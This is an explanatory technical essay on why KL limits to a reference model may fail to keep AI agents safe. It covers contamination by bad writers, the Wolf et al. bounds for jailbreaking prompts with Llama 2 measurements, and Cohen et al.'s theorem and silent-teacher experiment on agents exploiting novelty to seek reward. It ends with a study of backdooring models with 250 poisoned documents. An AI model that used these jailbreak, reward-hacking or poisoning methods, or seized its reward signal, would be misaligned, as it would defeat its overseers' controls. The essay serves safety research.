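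The weight rises only if bad writers write differently from trusted ones. If a fraudster's first twenty paragraphs are indistinguishable from honest work, the weight stays at ε until the twenty-first, so a low ε_h doesn't show that the writer is honest. When contamination is by step, the weight always stays at ε.

### The agent's own output as evidence

A model trained to predict text treats the whole history as the work of the people it imitates, including the parts that the agent wrote. The agent's earlier actions therefore change the weight of the bad writers. Suppose ε = 0.1% and the agent takes an action that a bad writer is 100 times more likely to take than the other writers are. The weight goes from 0.1% to 9%. A second such action takes it to 91%, and a third to 99.9%, after which the reference itself predicts bad behaviour. The first action may have been an accident, such as an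 honest mistake that looks like fraud.

This feedback rarely has a large effect when nothing favours bad actions. When the reference generates text by itself, the average of ε_h over the histories it might produce stays at ε. The weight therefore reaches one half in at most a fraction 2ε of episodes, or one in 5,000 at ε = 10⁻⁴. Runaway bad behaviour becomes common only when something selects for histories that point to a bad writer. A proxy reward that favours the first bad step can do this, and so can a user who writes the prompt.

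Good behaviour reinforces itself in the same way. When an agent declines a dishonest request, it adds a sentence to the context that trusted writers are more likely to produce than bad writers, and this lowers the bad writers' weight for the rest of the episode.

### A range of answers

The formula for ε_h requires ν(h), the probability that the bad writers would produce this particular history, and developers do not know ν. Statisticians who practise robust Bayes deal with such ignorance by reporting the range of answers over a whole class of priors. A prior is an assignment of probabilities to hypotheses before the data arrive, and here the hypotheses are the possible writers. Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ϵ-Contaminated Priors*, studied the class

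(1 − ε)p₀ + εq,

where p₀ is the prior that an expert has stated, q is a contaminating prior, and ε is the amount of error in p₀ that seems possible.

Peter Huber had already worked out the range for a completely arbitrary q in 1973. Al-Labadi and Evans (2015), in *Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures*, restate the result. For any set A of writers, let P₀(A | h) be the posterior probability of A under p₀ alone, and let k = ε/(1 − ε). Let r(A) be the highest probability that any single writer in A gives to the history, divided by the average probability that p₀ gives to it. Then

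highest P(A | h) = ( P₀(A | h) + k·r(A) ) / ( 1 + k·r(A) ),

lowest P(A | h) = P₀(A | h) / ( 1 + k·r(not A) ).

The value is highest when q puts all its weight on the writer in A who best fits the history, and lowest when all its weight is on the best-fitting writer outside A.

Suppose p₀ covers only trusted writers and A is the set of bad ones. Then P₀(A | h) is zero, and the highest posterior weight of A is k·r(A)/(1 + k·r(A)). This is the formula for ε_h with the best-fitting bad writer in place of ν. The table uses ε = 0.1%.

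| Probability of the history under p₀ | Probability under the best-fitting bad writer | Highest posterior weight |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 0.1% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁶ | 50% |
| 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁶ | 99.9% |

Contamination therefore matters most in histories that trusted writers almost never produce but some bad writer produces fairly often, such as a session in which someone with administrator access is switching off the audit logs one by one. A history that is equally rare under both, with probability 10⁻¹² for example, would leave the bad writer's weight at 0.1%. Agents on new kinds of task may well reach histories where contamination matters, and novelty causes separate problems for a reference model that has to learn from finite data.

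Statisticians have found the same dependence on surprise in ordinary problems. Al-Labadi and Evans call it prior-data conflict when the data point to a value in the tails of the prior. They show that certain Bayesian inferences are robust when there is no such conflict but may not be when there is. Pericchi (1998) notes in *Sets of Prior Probabilities and Bayesian Robustness* that classes of priors built around a base prior give less precise answers when the data disagree with the base prior.

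The lowest posterior weight in all three rows is zero, because the contamination might consist of writers who would never have produced this history. The range in the last row is therefore 0 to 99.9%. To get a single answer, Berger and Berliner also study choosing the prior in the class that makes the observed data most probable, which they call the Type-II maximum likelihood prior. If q is arbitrary, this method puts all of q on the best-fitting writer, trusted or bad. In the last row, if no trusted writer fits the history as well as the best bad one, the answer is 99.9%. An overseer who used this method would trust p₀ on ordinary histories but quickly become suspicious on strange ones.

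### Restricting the contamination

Allowing an arbitrary q is arguably far too pessimistic. Suppose that a history has 100 tokens and trusted writers give each of them a probability of about 10%. The whole history then has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰⁰, even if the text is ordinary. A bad writer who was certain to produce this text would give it a probability 10¹⁰⁰ times higher. Even at ε = 10⁻⁵⁰, the highest posterior weight would be practically 100%. For long texts, the range of posterior weights would always run from about 0 to 1, so an overseer would learn nothing from it. Pericchi similarly complains that the still larger class of all possible priors seldom gives a useful answer.

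The usual reply is to allow only reasonable contaminations. Berger and Berliner consider symmetric contaminations with a single peak, and contaminations that leave the whole prior with a single peak. Sivaganesan and Berger worked out the posterior ranges for single-peaked contaminations in 1989. Sivaganesan (1993), in *Range of the Posterior Probability of an Interval for Priors*, requires the contaminated prior to keep the same peak as the original. In his numerical example, the unknown quantity has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 2, the measurement error has variance 1, and ε is 0.1. The example measures how far contamination can move the probability of an interval that has a 95% posterior probability under the original prior. The middle column applies Huber's formulas to the same example.

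| Measurement | Range with arbitrary contamination | Range if the prior keeps its single peak |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (ordinary) | 86% to 96% | 94.5% to 95.1% |
| 3.0 (surprising) | 55% to 97% | 86.1% to 96.3% |

The restriction helps a great deal, but the surprising measurement still gives a much wider range.

Moreno, Martinez and Cano (1996), in *Local Robustness and Influence for Contamination Classes of Prior Distributions*, argue that experts are usually less sure about the tails of a prior than about its centre, so ε should vary by region. They suggest raising it from 0.1 in the centre to 0.4 in the tails. In one of their examples, a uniform ε of 0.2 left a posterior probability uncertain by 0.21, while an ε of 0 in the centre and 0.5 in the tails reduced the uncertainty to 0.13. The equivalent for a reference model would be to assume a low contamination fraction for subjects that many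 people write about and a high one for obscure subjects where a few people wrote most of the text.

Text has no natural peak, but a limit on the likelihood ratio can play the same role. If no bad writer is more than three times as likely as trusted writers to produce any given sentence, ten sentences can raise a weight of 10⁻⁴ to at most 86%. Such limits suit honest errors of judgement better than deliberate attacks. A spammer who posts one page thousands of times comes close to the extreme hypothetical writer, because after the first few words the rest of the page is almost certain. The pessimistic class may therefore be more realistic for malicious contamination than it looks.

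### Bayesian brittleness

So far only the prior has been in doubt, but the likelihood (the probability of the data under each hypothesis) can also be wrong. *Robust Predictive Uncertainty and Double Descent* (2026) allows for contamination of both in a simple machine-learning model. In *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013) prove that extremely small errors in the likelihood can be disastrous.

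The argument begins with a case in which Bayes' rule is robust. A bag holds 102 coins, of which 101 are fair and one always lands heads. Someone draws a coin and gets ten heads in ten flips. The probability that it is the unfair coin is about 91%, and someone who wrongly believes that the bag holds 100 coins would still calculate about 91%.

In their brittle case, the aim is to estimate the mean of an unknown distribution over the numbers between 0 and 1 from a single measurement, which comes out at about one half. The first model is a family of smooth distributions, some concentrated near 0 and some near 1, and it gives an estimate of one half. The second model is the same except in a tiny window around the measured value, where it divides the density by a billion for all but the 0.1% of the family most concentrated near 1. The two models are almost identical in total variation before the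 measurement, but afterward the second gives an estimate close to 1, because only that 0.1% could plausibly have produced the data. A similar change gives an estimate close to 0.

Owhadi and colleagues prove this more generally. Under weak conditions, changes to any model of a continuous quantity can produce almost any conclusion, even if the changes are arbitrarily small in total variation and however much data there is, provided the data are precise enough. They describe Bayesian methods as robust when the number of possible outcomes is finite, but they expect finely divided versions of continuous problems to be brittle too. Text of limited length has a finite number of possible values, but it resembles the finely divided case because there are so many possible texts that each has a tiny probability.

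One objection is that these worst cases are contrived, because they are chosen after seeing the data. Owhadi and colleagues answer that all sensitivity analysis of this kind works that way. They add that the worst cases are not isolated, since the directions in which a small change is harmful multiply as data accumulate. The statistician Christian Hennig objected to related examples, in which the prior rules out the truth, in the discussion of an update by Owhadi and Scovel (2015), also titled *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*. He argued that Bayesians can avoid priors that look silly. Owhadi and Scovel replied that if the model is misspecified, even a smooth and sensible-looking prior is not robust in their sense. They agreed with another commenter that dividing the possible outcomes coarsely enough restores robustness, though the method can then learn less.

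Hennig's reply is reasonable for a statistician who picks a prior, but a reference model's prior over writers comes from its training data, some of which an attacker may have supplied. The attacker can publish pages containing a peculiar phrase and later type that phrase into a prompt, so that the prompt matches the contamination. If the phrase has a probability of 10⁻¹² among trusted writers and is certain on the attacker's pages, a prior share of one in a million becomes odds of a million to one that the writer is the attacker.

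The choice of distance also matters. Sprungk (2019), in *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems*, proves that a small change in the prior moves the posterior by at most 2/Z times as much, with both changes measured in total variation. Z is the average fit of the data under the prior, on a scale where no hypothesis scores above 1. If the best-fitting bad writer scores exactly 1, the first row of the earlier table has Z = 1, so contamination of 0.1% moves the posterior by at most 0.2%. The last row has Z = 10⁻⁶, which makes the bound useless. Sprungk measures changes in the likelihood by the difference in its logarithm. By that measure, the window in the brittle example is a large change, about 21 nats for nearly every hypothesis. The change is small in total variation, for the same reason that total variation makes a poor safety limit.

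Owhadi and colleagues also show that robustness conflicts with learning. They limit how far any distribution in their class can depart, by a factor of α, from a fixed benchmark probability for the data. In an example where the highest prior value of the quantity of interest is one half, its highest posterior value is

1 / (1 + 1/α²).

With α = 1 this stays at one half, so the data provide no information. With α = 2 it is 0.8, and with α = 10 it is 0.99. The same arithmetic applies to the posterior weight, since α² is the largest possible likelihood ratio. A reference model whose posterior weights never changed would be immune to hostile context, but it also couldn't learn a task from examples or continue a document in its original style, and those abilities are much of what makes a language model useful.

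### Prompts that raise the weight

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) applies this kind of reasoning to language models. Its framework, Behavior Expectation Bounds, scores every sentence from −1 to +1 on a behaviour such as politeness or honesty. A model's behaviour after a given prompt is the average score of the next sentence it would write.

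They write the model as a mixture of components, for example one for each source of training data, and group these into a well-behaved part τ and an ill-behaved part ν. This gives the familiar mixture with weight ε on ν. The important assumption, distinguishability, is that in text generated by ν, the log-probability of each new sentence is on average at least β nats higher under ν than under τ, however long the text already is. They also assume that ν's average score stays at or below some negative number γ after every prompt.

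Their main theorem is that some prompt can then bring out the bad component for any ε above zero. To bring the model's average score below γ + t, where t is a tolerance, a prompt of

( ln(1/ε) + ln(1/t) + ln 4 ) / β

sentences is enough. The proof constructs the prompt by drawing sentences from ν itself, so each sentence adds at least β nats on average to the log odds. Under a further assumption about how much this evidence varies, most prompts drawn from ν work if they are long enough.

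In the earlier example, where β is ln 3, twelve sentences are enough for an attacker if ε = 10⁻⁴ and the tolerance is 0.1. Cutting the bad writers' share ten-thousandfold, to 10⁻⁸, raises this to only 21.

Developers often put a protective prompt before the user's text, telling the model to be helpful and harmless. Wolf and colleagues prove that this lengthens the attack but doesn't prevent it. If a protective sentence can shift the log odds by at most β′ nats towards the trusted writers, the attacker needs roughly β′/β extra sentences for each protective sentence, plus a smaller term for random variation. A label marking text as coming from a trusted source is the same kind of evidence.

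In a conversation, the model's own replies help protect it. A model that starts out well behaved will probably refuse a user who simply asks for a racist statement, and that refusal makes later refusals more likely. The theorem for conversations therefore requires extra hostile text in proportion to the length of the model's replies. Best-of-n sampling, which chooses the best-behaved of n responses each time, adds only ln(n)/β sentences to the hostile text required, or about four when n = 100 and β = ln 3.

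### Measurements on Llama 2

Wolf and colleagues tested the framework on Meta's Llama 2 models, released in 2023. No method exists for extracting a model's true components, so they used substitutes. They fine-tuned a copy of the 13-billion-parameter chat model on statements showing the bad side of a trait such as agreeableness, then used the copy as ν and the original as τ. For agreeableness, β was about 20 nats per sentence and β′ about 30. At 20 nats, a single sentence outweighs a starting weight of one in a hundred million.

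They then gave the chat model increasingly long prompts written by the badly behaved copy. The chat model's predictions moved towards the copy's, and a curve fitted to this change implied that about three sentences would give the two components equal weight. The model's measured behaviour worsened after a similar number. The default protective prompt delayed this by about one sentence. Across the behaviours they tested, they estimate ln(1/ε) at between 18 and 30, so prompts of a few sentences were enough even though the bad component's estimated starting weight was only between about one in 66 million and one in ten trillion.

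Repeating the experiment on a model without RLHF gave a β about five times smaller. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that RLHF makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to distinguish from good behaviour. If so, the first effect increases the number of sentences an attacker needs, and the second reduces it. To keep that number about the same when β is five times larger, RLHF would also have to make ln(1/ε) five times larger, which would mean reducing a weight of 1% to one in ten billion.

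These measurements probably overstate how easily a prompt can reveal a real bad writer. A model fine-tuned on a narrow set of unpleasant statements writes little else, whereas a competent fraudster mostly writes ordinary text. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that the logarithmic formula no longer holds if the difference between the components shrinks as the text goes on. One experiment also used the chat model as the trusted component, while the other used the same model as the whole mixture, so their estimates of β and ε are hard to combine. The results are good evidence that a few sentences could change this model's behaviour, but weaker evidence that the cause was a mixture of writers.

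The theorems also apply only to the next sentence from a model with fixed weights and no other controls while it runs. Wolf and colleagues recommend work on methods for controlling a model while it runs, such as adjusting its internal activations. Another possible defence is a proxy reward that penalises bad behaviour even after a hostile prompt. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and λ = 0.1, the best penalised policy can cut the odds of bad behaviour by a factor of up to e¹⁰, or about 22,000. This offsets 10 nats of the attacker's evidence. The attacker can make up the difference with about nine more sentences that are each three times likelier from a bad writer, or with half a sentence at the 20 nats per sentence measured for agreeableness.

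## When the reference is itself a learned guess

The mixture (1 − ε)τ + εν describes a reference model that reproduces its data exactly. Real reference models learn from a finite number of examples, so they are guesses about how people behave, and they are least reliable in situations the examples don't cover. Cohen and colleagues argue that an agent can exploit this uncertainty even if everyone who supplied the data was trustworthy. As before, formulas and figures without a named source are original calculations.

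### Distances that don't add up

Unlike ordinary distances, KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality. So even if an agent is close to the reference in KL divergence, and the reference is close to the trusted policy, the agent can still be far from the trusted policy.

Cohen and colleagues prove this with a coin example. The trusted policy τ always produces tails. The reference ρ is an imperfect copy that produces heads with a small probability, say 1%, and the agent π behaves exactly like the reference. The agent's divergence from the reference, KL(π‖ρ), is then zero, and KL(τ‖ρ) is only 0.01 nats. But KL(π‖τ) is infinite, because the agent sometimes produces heads and the trusted policy never does. A more accurate reference doesn't change this unless its probability of heads is exactly zero.

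Training the reference model ρ to predict the policy τ makes KL(τ‖ρ) small, and limiting the agent π's distance from the reference makes KL(π‖ρ) small. A safety guarantee would need KL(π‖τ) to be small too, but it can be arbitrarily large even when the other two are small.

An honest learner has good reason to leave some probability on heads even after seeing only tails. A statistician who starts by treating every possible bias of the coin as equally likely, then sees 98 tails in a row, gives heads a probability of 1% on the next toss. For an agent, a reference that makes this prediction is no different from one that copies a known mixture in which one writer in a hundred always produces heads. More data would help here, since 9,998 tails in a row would lower the probability of heads to one in 10,000. The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues concerns situations where more data hardly helps.

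### Hypotheses that the data can't rule out

The theorem is about a Bayesian imitator, a predictor that averages over many hypotheses about the demonstrators and weights each by how well it fits the data. The starting weights come from description length, where the description length K(x) of an object x is the number of bits in the shortest computer program that specifies it. A billion zeros have a short description, because a program can print zeros in a loop, while a billion random digits have no description much shorter than the digits themselves. Solomonoff induction, a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, takes all the programs that make predictions as its hypotheses and gives a program of n bits a starting weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight.

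Cohen and colleagues study a setting in which trusted people take the first actions in one long history, the imitator learns from them, and then the agent takes over. Because the reward is imperfect, the designers want to keep the agent from earning nearly the maximum. An agent that reads its reward from a measuring device, for example, might earn the most by seizing the device and keeping people away from it.

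Take any hypothesis about the demonstrators, such as that they answer email politely and accurately. Now write a second program that makes the same predictions until some event E happens for the first time, and afterwards predicts that the demonstrators will do whatever earns the most reward. This twin contains the whole of the original program, plus instructions for recognising E and for seeking reward. The extra length is at most

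Δ = K(E) + K(U) + K(v·ρ(h)) + d bits.

U is the rule that computes total reward from a history. It is usually very short, because it only adds up numbers. The program uses the third term to decide when it can stop searching for a better policy. In this term, v is the expected reward that the policy has to reach, and ρ(h) is the probability that the imitator's model gives to the history so far. The designer of the twin can set v to anything below the maximum, and so can make the product a simple number by giving up a little reward. The constant d covers the code for a search, Bayes' rule and a few "if" statements.

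Each twin therefore starts with at least 2^−Δ times the weight of its original. Trusted data can't change that ratio, because the two programs make identical predictions until E happens and so fit the data equally well. Every hypothesis has a twin, including the one that fits the data best. When E happens, the twins together hold at least 2^−Δ of the total weight, and the imitator gives any course of action at least 2^−Δ times the probability that a reward-seeker would give it. An agent that switches to seeking reward at that moment is therefore at a distance of

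KL(π‖ρ) ≤ Δ · ln 2.

This is the earlier bound ln(1/ε) on the penalty for copying the bad writers, with 2^−Δ in place of ε. As with contamination by writer, the agent incurs the penalty only once, and the bound doesn't depend on how long the agent acts or how much trusted data the imitator was trained on.

### Simple events never run out

More data does make the simplest event that can serve as E more complex, because events that have already happened can't be used. Cohen and colleagues compare the simplest unprecedented event in a person's second month of life with the simplest one in the past month. They prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, so the budget at which an agent can switch to seeking reward also rises extremely slowly.

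The proof uses the event "it is now step T", which is always new when it happens and is about as complex as the number T. Some very large numbers have very short descriptions. At step one million, the next power of two is 2²⁰, which a program can specify with little more than the number 20. At step one trillion, the next one is 2⁴⁰, which takes one or two more bits to specify. Exploiting the next power of two therefore takes only about one more nat after a millionfold increase in data.

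An agent with a budget can wait for such an event. Copying the reference uses none of the budget, so the agent can use all of it on the switch when E happens. This works if nothing in the task is urgent.

The proof gives little information about how long the wait will be. The next power of two can be as far ahead as the whole history is long, and the simplest remaining event may be much further off, too late to be of use to an agent that runs for a week. The claim that useful events are frequent rests instead on experience. Cohen and colleagues point to self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. Their example of an event is an action that will probably send an email to the White House. An agent could take such an action at any time, although doing so might use up some of its budget.

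### Contamination that nobody wrote

The imitator's uncertainty affects the agent like a contaminating policy with a share of 2^−Δ. Nobody in the data followed such a policy, so there is no document for a filter to remove. A budget of 10 nats is enough to copy the twins if Δ is 14 bits or less.

The uncertainty does little harm if the imitator acts alone. A hypothesis with a weight of one in 22,000 determines what happens in about one run in 22,000, but an agent with a budget of 10 nats can follow it every time. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, examine six arguments that a very advanced imitator of humans could cause human extinction and reject them all. This is consistent with the theorem, which requires an optimiser that seeks out the imitator's unlikely hypotheses.

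Real contamination adds to this uncertainty and may make it easier to exploit. Suppose fraudsters wrote one page in a billion. To predict those pages well, a hypothesis must describe how fraudsters write. A twin that switches to fraud after E can reuse this description, so it needs only K(E), a short pointer to the right part of the program and a little code for the switch. If these take 15 bits in total, the fraudsters' weight after E is at least one in 33,000. Copying them then takes at most 10.4 nats, compared with 20.7 at their true share. The imitator learned that share from familiar situations, and the data can't show that it stays the same in new ones.

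The 15-bit figure is invented, and nobody has measured the equivalent in a trained model. Still, the calculation suggests that even a very small ε gives less protection in new situations than the earlier formulas imply.

### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight language model from Mistral, using the version trained only to predict text. In a conversation between a teacher and a student, Mixtral wrote the student's lines with almost no randomness, and the agent wrote the teacher's lines with Mixtral as its reference. A small model called DistilBERT rated how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that rating as its reward. In ordinary conversations, a teacher whose students sound happy is probably doing something right.

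They built the budget into the agent. At each token, its network set the share of the remaining budget to use, and the program then blended the network's own probabilities with Mixtral's to match that amount. They raised the total budget slowly from zero during the first half of training. They trained three agents with a final budget of 20 nats and four with 10 nats, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

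The agents learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, so a conversation in which neither side speaks keeps earning 0.5 per reply. In one transcript, the student says "I didn't want to bother you" and the teacher doesn't answer. The 20-nat agents used much of their budget early on to reach this silence, then needed little more to maintain it. They also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the episode. The 10-nat agents' budget was too small for that change, and they were silent less reliably.

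Cohen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo compare pairs of transcripts.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat agent v. Mixtral | 11% v. 89% | 4% v. 96% |
| 10-nat agent v. Mixtral | 15% v. 85% | 29% v. 71% |
| 20-nat agent v. 10-nat agent | 18% v. 82% | 14% v. 86% |

Cohen and colleagues then doubled the episodes to 512 tokens, kept the limit on total divergence the same and trained the agents further. This halved the average divergence per token, but the 10-nat agents were still silent in about the same fraction of their turns, and the 20-nat agents in a larger fraction. A longer episode leaves more time after the switch, when staying silent adds little divergence. They therefore recommend that developers consider total divergence rather than divergence per token.

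If the teacher was silent in at least one in e¹⁰ (about 22,000) of the conversations in the training data, 10 nats would be enough to copy that silence. Cohen and colleagues think even that share is implausibly high for a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to remarks like the student's. If they are right, the agent is more than 10 nats from the people who produced the data but at most 10 from the model of them, and the difference comes from the model's uncertainty.

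This is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody counted the conversations. Web text includes broken transcripts and blank templates in which speaker labels repeat with nothing between them. The 10-nat agents were only partly silent. If an agent stayed silent throughout half of its episodes, 10 nats would allow this even if only one conversation in 1.9 billion had a silent teacher. The 20-nat agents were more consistently silent, but e²⁰ is about 485 million, and it is easy to believe that one in that many conversations has a silent teacher.

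The small penalty for staying silent is more convincing. Each empty turn raises the probability the model assigns to silent teachers, so the agent had to make the pattern likely only once. A commenter discussing Cohen and colleagues on the forum LessWrong compares the result to adversarial images, where small changes to a photograph can get it classified as almost anything. The commenter suggests checking that text looks normal at several scales, from single tokens to a summary of the whole, but notes that nobody has tested whether silence would look any stranger in a summary.

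Another LessWrong commenter, in *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, expects the same weakness in ordinary training. The commenter thinks a KL penalty keeps individual sentences natural but does little to restrain long-term plans, so a model can write beautiful paragraphs that end in blatant reward hacking. This is an intuition rather than a measurement, but it fits the teacher experiment, where most individual tokens incurred almost no KL penalty.

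### How much the theorem says about real models

The theorem predicts a switch to behaviour that is simple because it maximises reward, since "earn as much as possible" is a short instruction even if carrying it out is complicated. Silence probably was the best policy for this reward, but it is also simple to describe without mentioning reward. Cohen and colleagues say they didn't verify this step, and in their 2024 abstract they describe current systems as "too weak to exhibit this theorized failure precisely". Models have become far more capable since then. The experiment does support the other steps, namely that a predictive model leaves some probability on simple behaviour that its demonstrators would avoid, and that an optimiser can find and amplify it.

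The size of Δ is another difficulty. A budget of 10 nats covers about 14 bits, which is less than two typed characters. Even a compact search program of 100 bytes would take 800 bits, or about 555 nats. At the budgets in the experiment, the theorem guarantees the agent nothing if the programs are written in an ordinary programming language. But total budgets can be much larger in long tasks. If designers allow an average of 0.04 nats per token, as in the 10-nat experiment, and enforce only the total, the budget reaches 555 nats after about 14,000 tokens.

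The number of bits also depends on the programming language. In *Solomonoff induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) points to this as a general weakness of the theory. Two versions of Solomonoff induction that use different universal languages can differ by any factor in the probability they assign to the same sequence. In a language with a built-in command for seeking reward, d would be tiny, but in others it could be huge. The theorem holds in all of them, but we can't tell from it which one resembles a neural network.

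Cohen and colleagues cite the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever's view that neural networks generalise well because they approximate a preference for short programs. Sterkenburg thinks such claims have very little content. Solomonoff induction is not computable, and any computable method counts as an approximation of it under some choice of programming language and limit on computing time. Recent work shows that some networks favour functions that a standard algorithm can compress. Sterkenburg treats this as a finding about one bias, which researchers should study directly, and not as evidence that networks are approaching a universal ideal.

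Cohen and colleagues agree that Solomonoff induction is unrealistic, but argue that it formalises extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so its failure is a warning about real systems as they become more careful and open-minded. That seems reasonable, partly because the proof doesn't need the full theory. Any Bayesian imitator is vulnerable if its hypotheses include people who behave normally until something new happens, and if those hypotheses have enough weight for the agent to exploit them within its budget. A language model could learn such hypotheses from the many novels in which a loyal servant turns on the household once the master is away. How much weight a particular model gives to such a change has to be measured, and the teacher experiment did this only for silence.

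### Uncertainty as an alarm

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary imitator with a pessimistic one that asks for help when its hypotheses disagree. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) uses the same uncertainty differently and doesn't limit the agent's distance from a reference model. The agent maximises expected reward but hands control to a trusted mentor, such as a human operator, when the reward it expects falls too low.

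The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for rewards as low as −L, for some large L. After a long run of good rewards, the agent expects them to continue in familiar conditions. When a simple new event happens, some hypotheses with appreciable weight predict that every reward from then on will be −L. These hypotheses are also twins, but they concern the world instead of the demonstrators. The mentor takes over when expected reward falls to −1 or below. With L at one million, a two-in-a-million chance of permanent −L rewards is enough to trigger this.

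Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if L is at least 2^(K(E)+C), for some constant C, the optimising part of the agent never triggers E before a mentor does. Each extra bit in the description of E therefore doubles the L needed. They also prove that the agent eventually performs about as well as its best mentor almost all the time, although it consults the mentors less and less often.

The guarantee depends on the mentors, who can trigger E themselves. If they come from untrusted sources, one of them might do so deliberately and set a precedent. A larger L gives some protection against this. The general form of the result implies that if L is 1,000 times the minimum, the optimising part can't trigger E until E has happened at least 36 times. A few bad precedents therefore wouldn't remove the safeguard, although each might be a disaster.

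Ebtekar and Cohen report no experiments, and the agent is not computable. It also can't tell good novelty from bad, so it may avoid an achievement that its mentors could never have managed. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of Cohen and colleagues makes a similar complaint about imitation-based limits, which seem to work "right up until you want to use an AI to do something" that people can't do. Another commenter disagrees, arguing that wherever people can extrapolate from past rewards, they can probably extrapolate from normal behaviour too. The first replies that rewards extrapolate further, since a person could sensibly reward a cure for malaria without recognising any of the steps that led to it. Cohen and colleagues partly agree with the complaint, saying that their proposal could limit superhuman performance.

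### References that are too confident

An ideal Bayesian imitator becomes less certain in unfamiliar situations, but neural networks often become more certain. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, studied simulated robots whose reference was a network trained to copy expert movements. For each state, the network gives a normal distribution over actions. In a task where a robot hand opens a door, the variance of this distribution was small near the experts' movements and close to zero elsewhere, so the network was most confident where it had no data.

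They attribute this to the training method, which rewards the network for fitting the demonstrations and does nothing to keep it uncertain elsewhere. The effect on a distance limit is severe. If the agent's and the reference's actions both follow normal distributions, with means μ and μ₀ and standard deviations σ and σ₀, then

KL(π‖ρ) = ln( σ₀/σ ) + ( σ² + (μ − μ₀)² ) / ( 2σ₀² ) − ½.

Suppose the agent's mean differs from the reference's by 0.5 and the agent's standard deviation, σ, is 0.1. The divergence is 1.6 nats if the reference's standard deviation, σ₀, is 0.5, about 51 nats if it is 0.05, and about 1,300 nats if it is 0.01. A robot arm in a state unlike any in the demonstrations may need to stop or pull back. If the reference confidently predicts a push, a budget of 20 nats rules out the safer movement.

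With a penalty, the problem appears during training. Rudner and colleagues prove that the reference's contribution to each training update grows in proportion to 1/σ₀², so it can outweigh the reward and pull the agent towards the reference's bad guesses. They found that this made learning slow and unstable and worsened the agents' final policies. Common ways of regularising the reference didn't prevent it. Setting a minimum variance would stop the divergence from exploding, but they argue that the agent would still be pulled towards poor actions in unfamiliar states. Their solution is to make the reference a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data. Agents with this reference clearly outperformed the leading methods on a range of walking and hand-manipulation tasks.

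A Gaussian process helps because it loosens the limit in unfamiliar states, so the agent can learn from reward there. Cohen and colleagues want the limit to tighten in those same states. Which approach is better depends on whether the reward is still reliable there. In a simulated door-opening task it is, because the program can check whether the door is open. When the reward is a proxy and the reference learned partly from bad writers, neither is sure to be reliable. A loose limit then lets the agent exploit the proxy, while an overconfident reference can hold it to a bad guess.

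## How few documents it takes to change a trained model

Experiments show that bad writers can change a large model with very little text, far less than they would need if their influence equalled their share of the training data. In the largest experiment, 250 documents changed how models with up to 13 billion parameters behaved after a particular phrase, although those documents made up less than two millionths of the biggest training set. As before, formulas and figures without a named source are original calculations.

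### A fixed number of documents

Researchers call planted training data "poison". A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only after a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Earlier experiments measured poison as a percentage of the training data. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), for example, reports a backdoor that worked with 0.001% of tokens poisoned. Larger models train on more text, so the same percentage means more planted documents, which made large models look harder to attack.

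Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, fixed the number of poisoned documents instead. They trained models from scratch with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. They used about 20 tokens of training data per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then gibberish. They also trained the two smallest models on half and double the usual amount of data, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

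A successful backdoor made the model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The measure was perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of 50 meant the text was noticeably degraded. With 250 documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned share with 250 documents | ln(1/ε), in nats |
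|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 10.3 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 11.5 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 12.7 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 13.3 |

The share falls by a factor of about 22 from the first row to the last, but the backdoor worked about equally well in every row.

### Why a rare trigger makes the share irrelevant

The posterior weight explains most of this result. After a trigger, this weight depends on the poisoned share of the documents that contain the trigger, and clean documents without it don't affect that share. The table illustrates this with 250 poisoned documents that all contain a certain phrase, assuming the model reproduces the proportions in its data exactly.

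| How often trusted writers use the phrase | Bad writers' weight, 100 million documents | Bad writers' weight, 2 billion documents |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 100% | 100% |
| One document in a billion | 99.96% | 99.2% |
| One in a million | 71% | 11% |
| One in 10,000 | 2.4% | 0.12% |

Twenty times more clean data cuts the bad writers' weight by a factor of about twenty for a common phrase, as the simple view of influence predicts, but makes practically no difference for a phrase that trusted writers almost never use.

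The formula doesn't explain why 250 documents succeed and 100 fail, since even one document would be all the evidence about a phrase that appears nowhere else. The threshold probably comes from how neural networks learn. When Souly and colleagues packed more poisoned examples into each training step, the attack needed more of them in total to succeed. They suspect that it requires a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data. When they trained an existing model further (fine-tuning), raising the learning rate sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20.

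### Subjects as triggers

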